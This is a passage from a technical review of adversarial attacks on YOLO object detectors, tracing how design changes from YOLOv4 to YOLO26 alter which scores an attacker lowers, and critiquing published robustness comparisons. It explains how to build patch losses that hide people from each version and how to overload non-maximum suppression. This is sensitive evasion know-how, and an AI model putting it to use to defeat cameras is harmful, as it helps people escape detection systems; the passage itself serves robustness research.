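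TriPatch includes some newer detectors, but *Diff-NAT*, also from 2026, tests only YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4, two small variants and Faster R-CNN, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still builds on YOLOv2. Old detectors make it easier to compare a new method with earlier ones, but results on them are a poor guide to results on current models. Wang and colleagues tested two earlier patches, both made with YOLOv4-tiny, on that detector and on YOLOv12s, a small model from 2025. The GAN patch did better than the T-SEA patch on YOLOv4-tiny, with a success rate of 78.9% against 56.8%, but much worse on YOLOv12s, with 22.0% against 62.1%.

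## 2020 to 2023: YOLO drops anchor boxes and the objectness score

Most of the attacks described so far began with YOLOv2 or YOLOv3, where every candidate box has an objectness score that an optimiser can lower. Several teams redesigned the detectors between 2020 and 2023, and YOLOv8 has no objectness score. To attack it, a researcher first has to work out which of its outputs determines whether it detects a person.

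### YOLOv4 and YOLOv5: the same outputs from a different network

Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) designed YOLOv4 to be an accurate detector that anyone could train on a single ordinary GPU. They kept YOLOv3's detection head, so each candidate still has four box numbers, an objectness score and 80 class scores. At an input size of 608 pixels, AP on COCO rose from YOLOv3's 33.0% to 43.5%.

Part of the gain came from the layers before the head. In the new feature extractor, CSPDarknet53, some features bypass each group of layers and rejoin the rest afterwards, which saves computation. Each of its outputs can depend on a 725 by 725 pixel area. YOLOv3 passed information only from its coarse grids to its finer ones, and YOLOv4 added a second path that carries detail back to the coarse grids. These changes give every candidate more context. They may also let a patch away from a person affect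 that person's score, though distant pixels usually have less influence.

The best-known change to training is mosaic augmentation, which joins four training pictures into one. It trains the network to find objects outside their usual surroundings, and on its own it raised AP from 38.0% to 39.1%. Bochkovskiy and colleagues credited the idea to Glenn Jocher of Ultralytics.

Mosaic training may have made detectors sensitive to plain patches of mid-grey, the shade the code uses to fill gaps around the pictures. Bayer and colleagues found this sensitivity in all 28 detectors they tested and suspected the grey filling, but did not test the idea. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *YOLOv6*, had already found that AP fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points when they removed a thin grey border from the test images. Switching mosaic off late in training reduced this loss for two of three model sizes, which weakly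 supports the same explanation. If this explanation is right, a grey patch is not a neutral control for the effect of covering part of a person.

YOLOv4 also included self-adversarial training. The network first alters a training picture so that the object seems to be absent, then learns to detect the object in the altered picture. Bochkovskiy and colleagues gave no separate figure for its effect and did not test the finished detector against attacks.

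YOLOv4 trains every anchor that overlaps an object by more than a set amount to give a high objectness score, whereas YOLOv3 trained only one anchor per object. YOLOv4 therefore learns to predict several boxes for the same person, which gives an attacker more boxes to suppress.

YOLOv5 has the same kind of head and the same outputs. The main practical difference is that Ultralytics wrote it in PyTorch, a Python library that computes gradients automatically, whereas earlier versions used a framework written in C. It comes in five sizes, ranging from 1.9 million to 86.7 million weights according to Ramos and Sappa.

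### YOLOX: one box at each location

Developers had to choose anchor boxes by clustering the boxes in each dataset, and anchors chosen for one kind of picture suited others less well. Using three anchors per grid cell also tripled the number of predictions, which small devices can be slow to move between chips. *YOLOX* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore removed the anchors. Each grid cell predicts a single box directly, using two numbers for its position and two for its width and height. This change raised AP from 42.0% to 42.9% and cut the time per image from 11.6 to 11.1 milliseconds.

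Better loss functions had made this possible, according to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10*. Older losses added up errors in coordinates, so large objects counted for more than small ones. A box that is 10% too narrow is off by 30 pixels on a car 300 pixels wide, but by 3 on a pedestrian 30 pixels wide. A loss based on IoU treats the two errors equally, because the IoU is 0.9 in both cases.

YOLOX also splits the head into two branches, because recognising an object and finding its edges require different features. One branch produces the class scores, and the other produces the box and the objectness score. The split raised AP by 1.1 points and made training converge faster.

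Ge and colleagues then increased the number of locations that learn from each object. Expanding from the cell at the object's centre to the surrounding three-by-three block raised AP from 42.9% to 45.0%. SimOTA, which chooses the nearby locations with the smallest combined class and box errors for each object, raised it to 47.3%. Dropping anchors left YOLOX with a third as many candidates as YOLOv3 at the same input size, but YOLOX trains more of them to respond to each person, so the two changes have opposite effects for an attacker.

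### YOLOv7 keeps objectness and YOLOv6 drops it

Two teams made opposite choices about anchors and the objectness score in 2022. *YOLOv7* (Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao, 2022) kept both and concentrated on improving accuracy without slowing the finished detector. One improvement was an auxiliary head, an extra set of outputs partway through the network that helps with training. Only the final head produces the detections, so an attacker still gets the same 85 numbers for each candidate.

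Li and colleagues removed the anchors from YOLOv6, which made their small test model 51% faster and raised its AP from 29.4% to 30.7%. They then trained three sizes of the detector with and without an objectness score to test whether the score helped.

| Model | AP without objectness | AP with objectness |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv6-N | 35.0% | 33.9% |
| YOLOv6-S | 42.9% | 41.4% |
| YOLOv6-M | 48.0% | 46.5% |

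The objectness score lowered the accuracy of all three. Li and colleagues thought it conflicted with their training method, which already trains the class scores and the boxes to agree, because a third output would have to agree with both. They did not test this explanation, but accuracy dropped consistently enough for them to leave objectness out.

### YOLOv8: 8,400 locations and blurred edges

Ultralytics released YOLOv8 in 2023 as code, without a research paper, so no published experiment supports its decision to drop objectness. The YOLOv6 result is the closest available evidence. Ramos and Sappa give two reasons for dropping the anchors: preset shapes may not suit a user's own data, and fewer boxes make NMS faster.

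At an input size of 640 pixels, YOLOv8 has three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Each cell gives one candidate:

$$80^2+40^2+20^2=6{,}400+1{,}600+400=8{,}400$$

With three anchors per cell, the same grids would give 25,200.

YOLOv8 also predicts the edges of a box differently. For each of the four sides, it outputs 16 raw numbers, which a softmax turns into probabilities for distances of 0 to 15 cells from the centre of the current cell. The predicted distance is the average of these distances, weighted by probability. For example, if cells are 16 pixels wide and the left edge has probabilities of 0.1 for two cells, 0.7 for three and 0.2 for four, the average is 3.1 cells, which puts the edge 49.6 pixels to the left of the centre.

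This method can represent uncertainty about an edge that is blurred or hidden. In YOLOv6 it improved AP by only 0.1 to 0.2 points and slowed the smallest model from 1,226 to 1,022 frames per second, so Li and colleagues used it only in the larger models. The method has no direct effect on whether YOLOv8 detects a person, because the confidence does not depend on these numbers.

Ultralytics' code splits the raw output into 64 box numbers and one score per class, with no objectness score. MMYOLO, a separate implementation of the same design, also returns only class scores and boxes. The table compares the versions after the code converts the raw box numbers into four coordinates.

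| Version | Anchor boxes | Objectness score | Candidates at 640 pixels | Numbers per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 | Yes | Yes | 25,200 | 85 |
| YOLOX | No | Yes | 8,400 | 85 |
| YOLOv6 | No | No | 8,400 | 84 |
| YOLOv7 | Yes | Yes | 25,200 | 85 |
| YOLOv8 | No | No | 8,400 | 84 |

The newer designs are simpler but not always more accurate. In *ODverse33*, Jiang and Zhong (2025) trained the YOLO versions on 33 datasets with the same settings. Average mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 78.5% for YOLOv5, 76.7% for YOLOv6, 78.3% for YOLOv7 and 78.1% for YOLOv8.

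### How the class score took over the work of objectness

YOLOv3 used the objectness score to filter out empty boxes. A detector without this score needs class scores that are low wherever there is no object. The class scores should also be higher for boxes that fit well, because NMS keeps the box with the highest score.

YOLOv6 and YOLOv8 achieve both with task-aligned assignment, which Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2021) introduced in *TOOD*. For each labelled object, the training procedure rates every candidate location by

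$$t=s^{\alpha}\times u^{\beta}$$

where $s$ is the candidate's current score for the correct class, $u$ is the IoU between its box and the object, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. The locations with the highest ratings become the positive examples for that object. The procedure then rescales their ratings so that the highest equals the largest IoU among them, and uses the results as targets for the class score. For all other locations, the target is 0 for every class.

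The table follows three positive candidates for one person, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=6$. The scores and IoUs are invented.

| Candidate | "Person" score now | IoU | Rating $t$ | New target for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.112 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.267 | 0.51 |

Candidate B currently has the highest score but the worst-fitting box, so training pushes its score down toward 0.21. Candidate A's target is 0.90. A single score now indicates whether an object is present, what it is and how well the box fits.

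### The attack loss for each version

Bayer and colleagues needed comparable patches for many detectors, so they adapted the loss to each design. For YOLOv7 they minimised the largest objectness score, as Thys and colleagues had done for YOLOv2. For YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 they minimised the largest class score:

$$L_{\text{v7}}=\max_i\, o_i,\qquad L_{\text{v8}}=L_{\text{v9}}=\max_{i,c}\, s_{i,c}$$

Here $i$ runs over the candidates and $c$ over the classes, and both scores are taken before the sigmoid and NMS. YOLOv9, a 2024 detector from the YOLOv7 team, can share YOLOv8's loss because it also has no objectness score. For YOLOv10, which has two detection heads, the loss adds the largest class scores from both.

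The next table shows what YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 might output for the best box around the same person. The values are again invented, and the numbers in brackets are the scores after the sigmoid.

| Output | YOLOv7 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Four adjustments to an anchor | Four distances, each from 16 raw numbers |
| Objectness | 3.0 (0.953) | None |
| "Person" score | 2.5 (0.924) | 2.0 (0.881) |
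| "Bicycle" score | −4.0 (0.018) | −4.0 (0.018) |
| Confidence for "person" | 0.953 × 0.924 = 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Number that the attack loss lowers | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Both detectors report the person with a confidence of 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv7 discards the box if its raw objectness falls by 2.8, to below about 0.16, and YOLOv8 discards it if the raw "person" score falls by 2.0, to below 0. YOLOv8 is not necessarily easier to fool, because a patch might lower one network's raw scores much more easily than the other's.

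Lowering the class score worked poorly for Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2, but that result should not carry over to YOLOv8, where the class score is the whole confidence rather than one factor in it. However, YOLOv8 has no single score that an attack can lower to suppress a box for all 80 classes, so it may still report the box under another label whose score is above the threshold.

### How an old loss can make a new detector look robust

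Attack code written for YOLOv2 reads the fifth number of each candidate, which is objectness. YOLOv8 also has a fifth number, so the code may run without an error, but in the raw output that number belongs to the distribution for the box's left edge, where it corresponds to a distance of four cells. Lowering it may move the edge but does not directly lower the "person" score.

In the converted output, the fifth number is the score for the first class, which for a detector trained on COCO happens to be "person". Old code could therefore work by luck, but two common steps would weaken it:

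- If the code applies a sigmoid, it does so for a second time, because YOLOv8's converted scores have already been through one. The result always lies between 0.5 and 0.73, and its gradient is even weaker for confident detections.
- If the code multiplies objectness by the "person" score, it actually multiplies "person" by "bicycle", the next class. In the example above, the product is only 0.016 before the attack has begun, and the gradient for the "person" score is about 56 times weaker than it should be. The terms for smoothness and printable colours could then determine most of the pattern.

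In all these cases the optimiser still produces a colourful patch, and YOLOv8 may still detect most people wearing it. A researcher who did not check whether the "person" score had fallen could wrongly conclude that YOLOv8 resists patches. A similar error is possible when the loss uses only the boxes that survive NMS. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvYOLO* that this discards the gradients of the other boxes, any of which may replace the one the attack removes.

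Dai and colleagues also show that detectors without anchors are not inherently resistant. They altered satellite images by up to 20 brightness levels per pixel, using the gradients of anchor-free YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLO11 models. The attacks cut the mAP of the model they were optimised on by about 99%, but cut the mAP of the other models by less than 25%. Attacks optimised on older, anchor-based models also transferred poorly to the newer ones. Altering a whole image is much easier than hiding a person with a patch, so the 99% drop is weak evidence of how well printed patterns would work. But the results show that a detector can withstand an attack made for another model and still fail against one made for it.

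The original YOLOv5 has anchor boxes and an objectness score, but Ultralytics' current software package supplies its YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models with the newer head, which has neither. Dai and colleagues call the newer version of YOLOv5 "YOLOv5su" to distinguish it from the original. If a paper names its target only as "YOLOv5", readers cannot tell whether the detector had an objectness score to lower.

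## 2024 to 2026: YOLO learns to give one box per object

YOLOv8 still relies on non-maximum suppression (NMS) to delete duplicate boxes. NMS adds time to every frame, and from 2019 researchers found ways to attack it directly. YOLOv10 (May 2024) and YOLO26 (January 2026) each have a second detection head that lets them run without NMS, so an attacker may have two sets of scores to lower.

### Attacks on NMS

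Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, evaded the overlap test in NMS by altering images so that YOLOv3's boxes shrank until they no longer overlapped. The simplest version of their loss averages two terms over the boxes of the attacked class:

$$L=\operatorname*{mean}_i\left[(s_i-1)^2+\left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image. The first term pushes the confidence towards 1, so that the box passes the threshold, and the second makes the box smaller. Another version minimised the overlap of every pair of boxes directly, but YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates form almost 57 million pairs.

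In the earlier example of two boxes on one pedestrian, the centres were 10 pixels apart. If an attack shrinks both boxes to a width of 8 pixels, their IoU falls from 0.82 to 0 and NMS keeps both. Across a whole image, this produces a dense mass of tiny boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues report that 99.9% of detections were false and that mAP fell to 0. They also made the attack work from a printed poster.

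Other attacks aim to slow the detector down. In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues optimised a single pattern that works on many images. It adds "phantom" boxes that NMS has to process but preserves the detections of real objects, so the operator is less likely to notice the attack. A later attack, Groundswell, places the phantoms where they interfere least with real objects. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), it raised the number of boxes entering NMS on YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000, three-quarters of YOLOv5's candidates at 640 pixels.

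The work of NMS grows faster than the number of boxes. If no box overlaps another enough to be deleted, NMS has to compare every pair, which takes about 5,000 comparisons for 101 boxes and 180 million for 19,000. A GPU can make many comparisons at once, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of comparisons.

### YOLOv10: two heads with different targets

Even without an attack, NMS can take longer than the network itself. In *YOLOv10*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed the smallest YOLOv8 at 6.16 milliseconds per image on a T4 GPU, of which the network took 1.77. But for the smallest YOLOv6, NMS added less than a millisecond.

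YOLOv8 produces duplicate boxes because its training gives several locations per object a target score above 0. Wang, Chen and colleagues added a second head with the same structure, but trained it to give a high score at only one location per object. They call this one-to-one assignment and the usual method one-to-many assignment.

The table returns to the three candidates for one person in the earlier example of task-aligned assignment. Both heads use the same rating.

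| Candidate | Rating | Target in the one-to-many head | Target in the one-to-one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.112 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C | 0.267 | 0.51 | 0 |

If both heads learned these targets exactly, the one-to-many head would score A and C above a threshold of 0.5, and NMS would have to delete C. The one-to-one head would report only A. It needs no NMS because it has learned to give duplicates low scores.

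One-to-one assignment gives the network less to learn from, because each object provides only one positive example. YOLOv10 therefore trains a one-to-one head and a one-to-many head together on shared features, then discards the one-to-many head after training. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this two-head training on the small version of YOLOv8 before making any other changes.

| Heads in training | NMS in use | AP | Time per image |
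|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-many only | Yes | 44.9% | 7.07 ms |
| One-to-one only | No | 43.4% | 2.44 ms |
| Both | No | 44.3% | 2.44 ms |

Training both heads recovered 0.9 of the 1.5 AP points lost by giving up one-to-many assignment. AP was also higher when both heads rated the same location best. It was 43.5% instead of 44.3% when the class score had less weight in the one-to-one head's rating than in the one-to-many head's.

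The remaining loss of accuracy depended on the size of the model. In the smallest YOLOv10, AP was 38.5% without NMS and 39.5% for a version trained and run in the old way. In the largest, both figures were 54.4%. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the gap in small models to neighbouring locations having similar features, which makes it hard for the head to give one location a high score and the next a low one. They found that features at different locations were less alike in larger models, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

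Most other versions from this period kept NMS. YOLOv9, YOLO11 and YOLOv12 are much like YOLOv8 from an attacker's point of view. YOLOv12 differs mainly in its feature extractor, which relies on attention, a method that lets the features at one position draw directly on those at distant positions. YOLOv10 also uses attention, but only on its coarsest features. In principle, attention could give a patch more influence over objects elsewhere in the picture.

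### YOLO26: lighter boxes and help for small objects

Ultralytics built YOLO26 on YOLO11 and adopted YOLOv10's two heads. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that YOLOv10 undertrained the one-to-one head, which is the one used at inference, because it gave both heads' losses equal weight throughout training. YOLO26 lowers the weight of the one-to-many loss from 0.8 to 0.1 during training and raises that of the one-to-one loss from 0.2 to 0.9. In a test on a modified YOLO11s, this schedule raised the one-to-one head's AP from 46.4% to 46.7%.

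YOLO26 also predicts boxes more simply. YOLOv8 uses 16 numbers to predict the distance from the centre of a cell to each side of the box, which limits that distance to 15 cells. With cells 32 pixels wide, the limit is 480 pixels, so no box can be wider than 960 pixels. This rarely matters in a 640-pixel image, but it can cut off large objects at higher resolutions. YOLO26 predicts each distance as a single number with no upper limit. At an input size of 1,280 pixels, this raised AP on large objects from 61.8% to 64.0%. It also makes the head smaller, which is most useful for the smallest models. Removing the 16-number method from YOLO11n cut its computation by 20%.

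YOLO26 also changes how training handles objects only a few pixels across. Task-aligned assignment considers only locations inside an object's labelled box. The finest grid has cells 8 pixels wide, so a smaller object may not contain the centre of any cell, and the network then learns nothing from it. YOLO26 therefore treats any width or height below 8 pixels as 16 when selecting candidate locations. A pedestrian 5 pixels wide and 12 tall counts as 16 by 12 for this step, but the network still learns to predict the true box.

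This change raised AP on small objects from 29.0% to 29.6%, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Enlarging small objects to 8 pixels instead lowered AP to 27.7%, and enlarging them to 32 pixels lowered it to 28.3%. AP varied so much between similar settings that chance may explain some of the gain.

The finished detector can use either head. The table gives its accuracy on COCO.

| Model | mAP, one-to-many head with NMS | mAP, one-to-one head without NMS |
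|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| YOLO26s | 48.6% | 47.8% |
| YOLO26m | 53.1% | 52.5% |
| YOLO26l | 55.0% | 54.4% |
| YOLO26x | 57.5% | 56.9% |

YOLO26 scores 0.6 to 0.8 points lower without NMS. The gap closes in the largest YOLOv10 but not in YOLO26x, even though YOLO26x has nearly twice as many weights. However, Jocher and colleagues compared two heads of the same YOLO26 network, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues compared YOLOv10 with a separately trained model.

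In their abstract, Jocher and colleagues give YOLO26's accuracy as 40.9% to 57.5% at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image. But according to its documentation, Ultralytics measured these speeds on the one-to-one head, which has a lower accuracy of 40.1% to 56.9%. Getting the higher accuracy requires NMS, which takes additional time.

### Which head is in use

When it launched YOLO26 in January 2026, Ultralytics said that removing NMS made the model faster, more stable and easier to run on different hardware. In the June paper, the one-to-one head is still the default. Ultralytics has since switched the default to the one-to-many head with NMS for the sake of accuracy, according to *New Release*, its announcement of software version 8.4.142. Operators who want to run without NMS now have to change a setting.

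Which head is used can also depend on the hardware. Some of the formats that developers use to run YOLO on phones and small devices do not support the operations the one-to-one head needs. According to Ultralytics, exports for Google's Edge TPU chips, Qualcomm's chips and several others fall back to the one-to-many head even if the operator requests the one-to-one head. Exports for Axelera's chips use the one-to-one head by default.

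An outsider may not be able to tell which head a camera uses, because both can output up to 300 boxes in the same format if the exported model includes NMS. The software removes the unused head when it prepares a model for use, so someone who obtains the model from a device may find only one head.

YOLO27 may divide the family further. In early December 2026, Ultralytics still listed it as unreleased, with no launch date. *What Is YOLO27?* describes a preview of the models, though its publisher, Roboflow, develops a competing detector. In the preview, the two smaller models keep both heads and use NMS by default. The two larger ones replace the heads with a transformer decoder, which refines a fixed set of candidate objects and needs no NMS. These plans may change before release.

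### Lowering two sets of scores

The YOLOv10 loss that Bayer and colleagues used, mentioned earlier, adds the largest class score from each head:

$$L_{\text{v10}}=\max_{i,c}\, s^{\text{many}}_{i,c}+\max_{i,c}\, s^{\text{one}}_{i,c}$$

As in their loss for YOLOv8, the scores are raw values. Both terms are useful because the heads have separate weights. The heads use the same features, so a patch that lowers one head's scores will probably lower the other's. But each head combines those features differently, so the other head could still detect the person if the patch is optimised on only one.

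Lowering the sum does not guarantee that both scores fall far enough. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of 0, and two patches give these invented results.

| Patch | Best score, one-to-many head | Best score, one-to-one head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Minimising the loss selects patch A because patch A gives the lower sum. Patch A hides the person from a camera that uses the one-to-many head, but not from one that uses the one-to-one head. Patch B hides the person from both. Minimising the larger of the two scores would select patch B. If a researcher knows which head the camera uses, only that head's score matters.

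*YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* notes that YOLOv10 stops the gradient at the one-to-one head during training, so that this head does not alter the shared features. A version of the code that Ultralytics published before YOLO26 also stops the gradient when the trained detector runs, by giving the one-to-one head a copy of the features that is detached from the gradient calculation. The head's scores still depend on the image, but backpropagation cannot carry their gradient back to the pixels.

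With this code, the second term of the loss has no effect on the patch. The optimiser works only against the one-to-many head, though the one-to-one head's score may also fall because the shared features change. A loss that used only the one-to-one head would give the pixels no gradient. Bayer and colleagues do not mention removing the barrier, so their YOLOv10 patches may have targeted only the head that YOLOv10 discards. A test like this could make a detector without NMS look more robust than it is. Researchers can correct the problem by removing the barrier, which does not change the detector's output.

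The design alone doesn't show which head is harder to fool. In the earlier example, if an attack suppresses only candidate A, the one-to-many head still has candidate C at 0.51, just above the threshold. The one-to-one head is trained to score C near 0, so it has no backup detection. But neighbouring scores tend to fall together, so a patch strong enough to suppress A would often suppress C as well.

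### What remains of the attacks on NMS

Slowing the detector by overloading NMS with phantom objects does not work on a one-to-one head, which does not use NMS. Phantom objects could still add work for later software, such as a program that tracks each object from frame to frame, but the head returns at most 300 boxes, which limits the extra work.

*Daedalus* loses only part of its effect. Shrinking the boxes doesn't help the attack when no later step checks whether they overlap. But an attack could still raise the one-to-one head's scores at many locations, and the detector would report false objects there. If enough of these false objects scored higher than a real person, they could fill all 300 places on the list and exclude the person.

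Removing NMS does not stop attacks that hide an object, because they do not depend on it. Attacks that do depend on NMS still have many possible targets, including every YOLO26 detector that runs with the current default setting.

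## 2024 to 2026: what comparisons of the versions measured

An attacker has different scores to lower in different YOLO versions, but these design differences aren't enough to tell which version is hardest to fool. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tried the same attacks on more than one version. Their rankings disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from how they set up their experiments.

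Dai and colleagues found with satellite images that a detector can withstand changes made for another model and still fail against changes made for it. Comparisons also depend on how researchers express the damage. *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) tested two versions of YOLOv3 with the same attack. The original lost 6.4 points of mAP from a starting value of 27.8%, and Ultralytics' version lost 8.9 points from 47.9%. Which version looks more robust depends on the measure, because the original lost fewer points but a larger share of its accuracy, 23% compared with 19%.

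### 280 patches on 28 detectors

Bayer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of patches. They optimised ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. The detectors included several sizes of YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, as well as YOLO-NAS, whose layout came from an automated search, and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector from outside the YOLO family. Using ten patches per detector is a strength, because a ranking based on one patch each may be partly luck. Hoory and colleagues' results on a parked car had suggested that two patches made in nearly the same way can differ widely.

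The patches came from INRIA photographs. The researchers pasted each one as a square in the middle of every person, with sides three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's box. On a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the patch covers 28% of the area. They compared mAP with and without the patch.

The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most resistant to patches from the other families. Patches made with YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 were also the most effective against other detectors. Within a family, larger networks usually produced patches that transferred better. YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models were poor sources of patches.

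Patches optimised against almost every other family hurt YOLO-NAS more than patches optimised against YOLO-NAS itself. An optimiser with full access to a network should find that network's weaknesses at least as well as one working on a different network, so the most likely explanation is that the optimisation against YOLO-NAS went badly. A researcher who had tested YOLO-NAS only on its own patches would have overestimated its resistance.

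Similar caution applies to the YOLOv10 results, because the model's code may have stopped the one-to-one head's gradient from reaching the patch. But patches made with YOLOv10 were among the best at fooling other detectors, so the optimisation must have worked at least partly, probably through the one-to-many head. The problem doesn't affect the finding that YOLOv10 resisted patches made with other models.

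Bayer and colleagues looked for a visible difference between good and bad patches by comparing the colours of the weak patches from a small YOLOv8 with those of all 280 patches. The distributions were nearly the same. Average red, for example, was 100 on the 0 to 255 scale for the weak patches and 97 overall. The arrangement of the colours must therefore matter more than the mix.

Repeating the test on COCO pictures of people gave broadly consistent results, and the same sources gave the weakest patches. But mAP fell further overall, and the YOLOv7 models were much more sensitive than on INRIA. Squares of random noise, which had almost no effect on INRIA, also lowered mAP noticeably on COCO, so part of the larger fall came from covering people up, which hinders detection more in cluttered pictures.

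The results are colour-coded grids without a number for each pair of detectors, so readers can judge the order of the detectors more reliably than the size of the gaps between them. Bayer and colleagues call their measure a relative drop but describe it as the difference between two mAP values. If it is a plain difference, accurate detectors had more mAP to lose, which makes the good results of the large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models more impressive.

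### Faint changes, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11

Apostolidis and Papakostas tested more versions, but used small changes across the whole image instead of patches. They attacked 42 models, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, with FGSM and PGD on 5,000 COCO images. The limit on the change to each pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), 0.1 is about 25 of 255 brightness levels, which is easy to see.

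They concluded that YOLOX was the most robust, particularly its large models. The table shows how much mAP the small and extra-large models lost to FGSM at the highest limit. The percentages are calculated from the published figures as shares of each model's mAP before the attack.

| Version | Small model, points lost | Small model, share lost | Largest model, points lost | Largest model, share lost |
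|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 11.5 | 29% | 8.6 | 17% |
| YOLOX | 5.6 | 21% | 4.3 | 12% |
| YOLOv6 | 9.3 | 22% | 7.6 | 15% |
| YOLOv8 | 10.8 | 26% | 7.2 | 14% |
| YOLOv9 | 9.9 | 23% | 7.0 | 13% |
| YOLOv10 | 10.2 | 23% | 7.5 | 15% |
| YOLO11 | 10.5 | 24% | 6.5 | 13% |

YOLOX has a clear lead when losses are measured in mAP points, but almost none when they are measured as a share of each model's original mAP. Its largest model lost 12.1% of its mAP, and YOLO11's largest lost 12.6%. Under PGD, YOLOX lost 7.9% and YOLO11 lost 7.8%. These percentage differences are too small to support a ranking.

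The two measures diverge because YOLOX started from a much lower mAP. Before the attack, Apostolidis and Papakostas resized every image to 640 by 640 pixels, which lowered the mAP of the largest YOLO11 from 54.7% to 51.6% and that of the largest YOLOX from 51.1% to 35.4%. The size of the YOLOX drop suggests that the way the images were prepared did not suit it. A detector that already misses the harder objects has fewer correct detections for an attack to remove, and those are probably of easy objects.

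There is some independent evidence for YOLOX's robustness. The researchers also tested ordinary image faults, such as blur and noise, without resizing the pictures. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values, lowered the largest YOLOX's score by 8.9 points from 51.1 (17%) and the largest YOLO11's by 14.3 points from 54.7 (26%). But ordinary noise is not optimised against a detector, so this advantage may not extend to attacks.

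Size had a much more consistent effect than version. In all seven families in the table, the largest model lost a smaller share than the small one, usually by 7 to 12 percentage points. The largest models differed from each other by at most about 5 points. Comparing a small model of one version with a large model of another is therefore likely to measure the effect of size.

### Which model supplied the gradients?

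Apostolidis and Papakostas describe their attacks as black-box, so the gradients must have come from another network, but they never name it. The source network could affect the ranking because attacks usually transfer better between similar networks. If it resembled YOLOv5 more than YOLOX, for instance, YOLOX would look more robust without being any harder to attack directly.

The attack was also weak. At a limit of 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels, FGSM lowered none of the 42 models' scores by more than 1.5 points. Chow and colleagues had cut a YOLOv3's mAP almost to zero with the same limit, using gradients from that model. Their changes lowered even a different YOLOv3's mAP by nearly 12 points. The datasets differ, but not enough to explain the gap. The 2025 figures mostly measure how well the detectors tolerate a poorly aimed disturbance. For the largest YOLO11, FGSM at the highest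 limit lowered the score by 6.5 points, hardly more than the 6.2 lost to ordinary Gaussian noise.

Some of the more detailed results may be due to chance. YOLOv9 detected toasters better under attack than before it, probably because the score for a single class is unstable. Apostolidis and Papakostas acknowledge that they tested only one trained copy of each model and could not run the usual tests of statistical significance.

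### A step larger than the limit

PGD did less damage than FGSM to all 42 models at the highest limit, although it is normally the stronger attack. The largest YOLO11, for example, lost 4.0 points under PGD and 6.5 under FGSM.

The step size is one likely reason. Apostolidis and Papakostas used ten steps of 0.1 each, although four of their five limits were below 0.1. For a pixel with a value of 0.50 and a limit of 0.03, the first step raises the value to 0.60, and the projection brings it back to 0.53. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 0.43, and the projection raises it to 0.47. The pixel can only move between the two ends of its range.

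For limits up to 0.05, each step is at least as long as the whole range, so it erases the effect of all the previous steps on the pixel's value. After $T$ steps the image is

$$x^{T}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{T-1})\big)$$

This is FGSM, except that it computes the gradient at the already altered image $x^{T-1}$ instead of the original $x$. The earlier steps only determine $x^{T-1}$.

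At the two highest limits, the large step can also leave the change incomplete. The table shows where a pixel can end up if it starts from its original value and isn't close to black or white.

| Limit | Possible changes after PGD | Change after FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 | The full limit, up or down | The full limit, up or down |
| 0.07 | 0.07 or 0.03, up or down | 0.07, up or down |
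| 0.1 | 0.1 up or down, or none | 0.1, up or down |

At a limit of 0.1, a pixel that rose by 0.1 returns exactly to its original value if the next step goes in the opposite direction. If many gradients change sign at the last step, much of the image ends up unchanged. This fits the results between limits of 0.05 and 0.07, where the damage to the largest YOLO11 grew by 1.4 points under FGSM but by only 0.5 under PGD.

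PGD may also have fitted the unnamed source model more closely than FGSM did, which would make it transfer less well. In either case, the PGD figures are not evidence that these detectors can resist a strong multi-step attack.

### Repainted cars in a simulator

Printed patterns are hard to compare fairly outdoors because the light, distance and angle change between photographs. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to repeat exactly the same scenes with different patterns on the cars and people. It varied the weather, location, distance, and camera height and direction, giving 7,200 pictures per attack. The main tests covered 20 attacks and 48 detectors.

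They mainly report recall because it directly measures how many objects an attack hides. The next table shows their results for cars with a random pattern and with ACTIVE, a whole-car camouflage that was their most effective attack on vehicles. The last two columns give the shares of recall and AP lost to ACTIVE, using the stricter AP that averages over several overlap thresholds.

| Detector | Recall, ordinary car | Recall, random pattern | Recall, ACTIVE | Recall lost | AP lost |
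|---|---|---|---|---|---|
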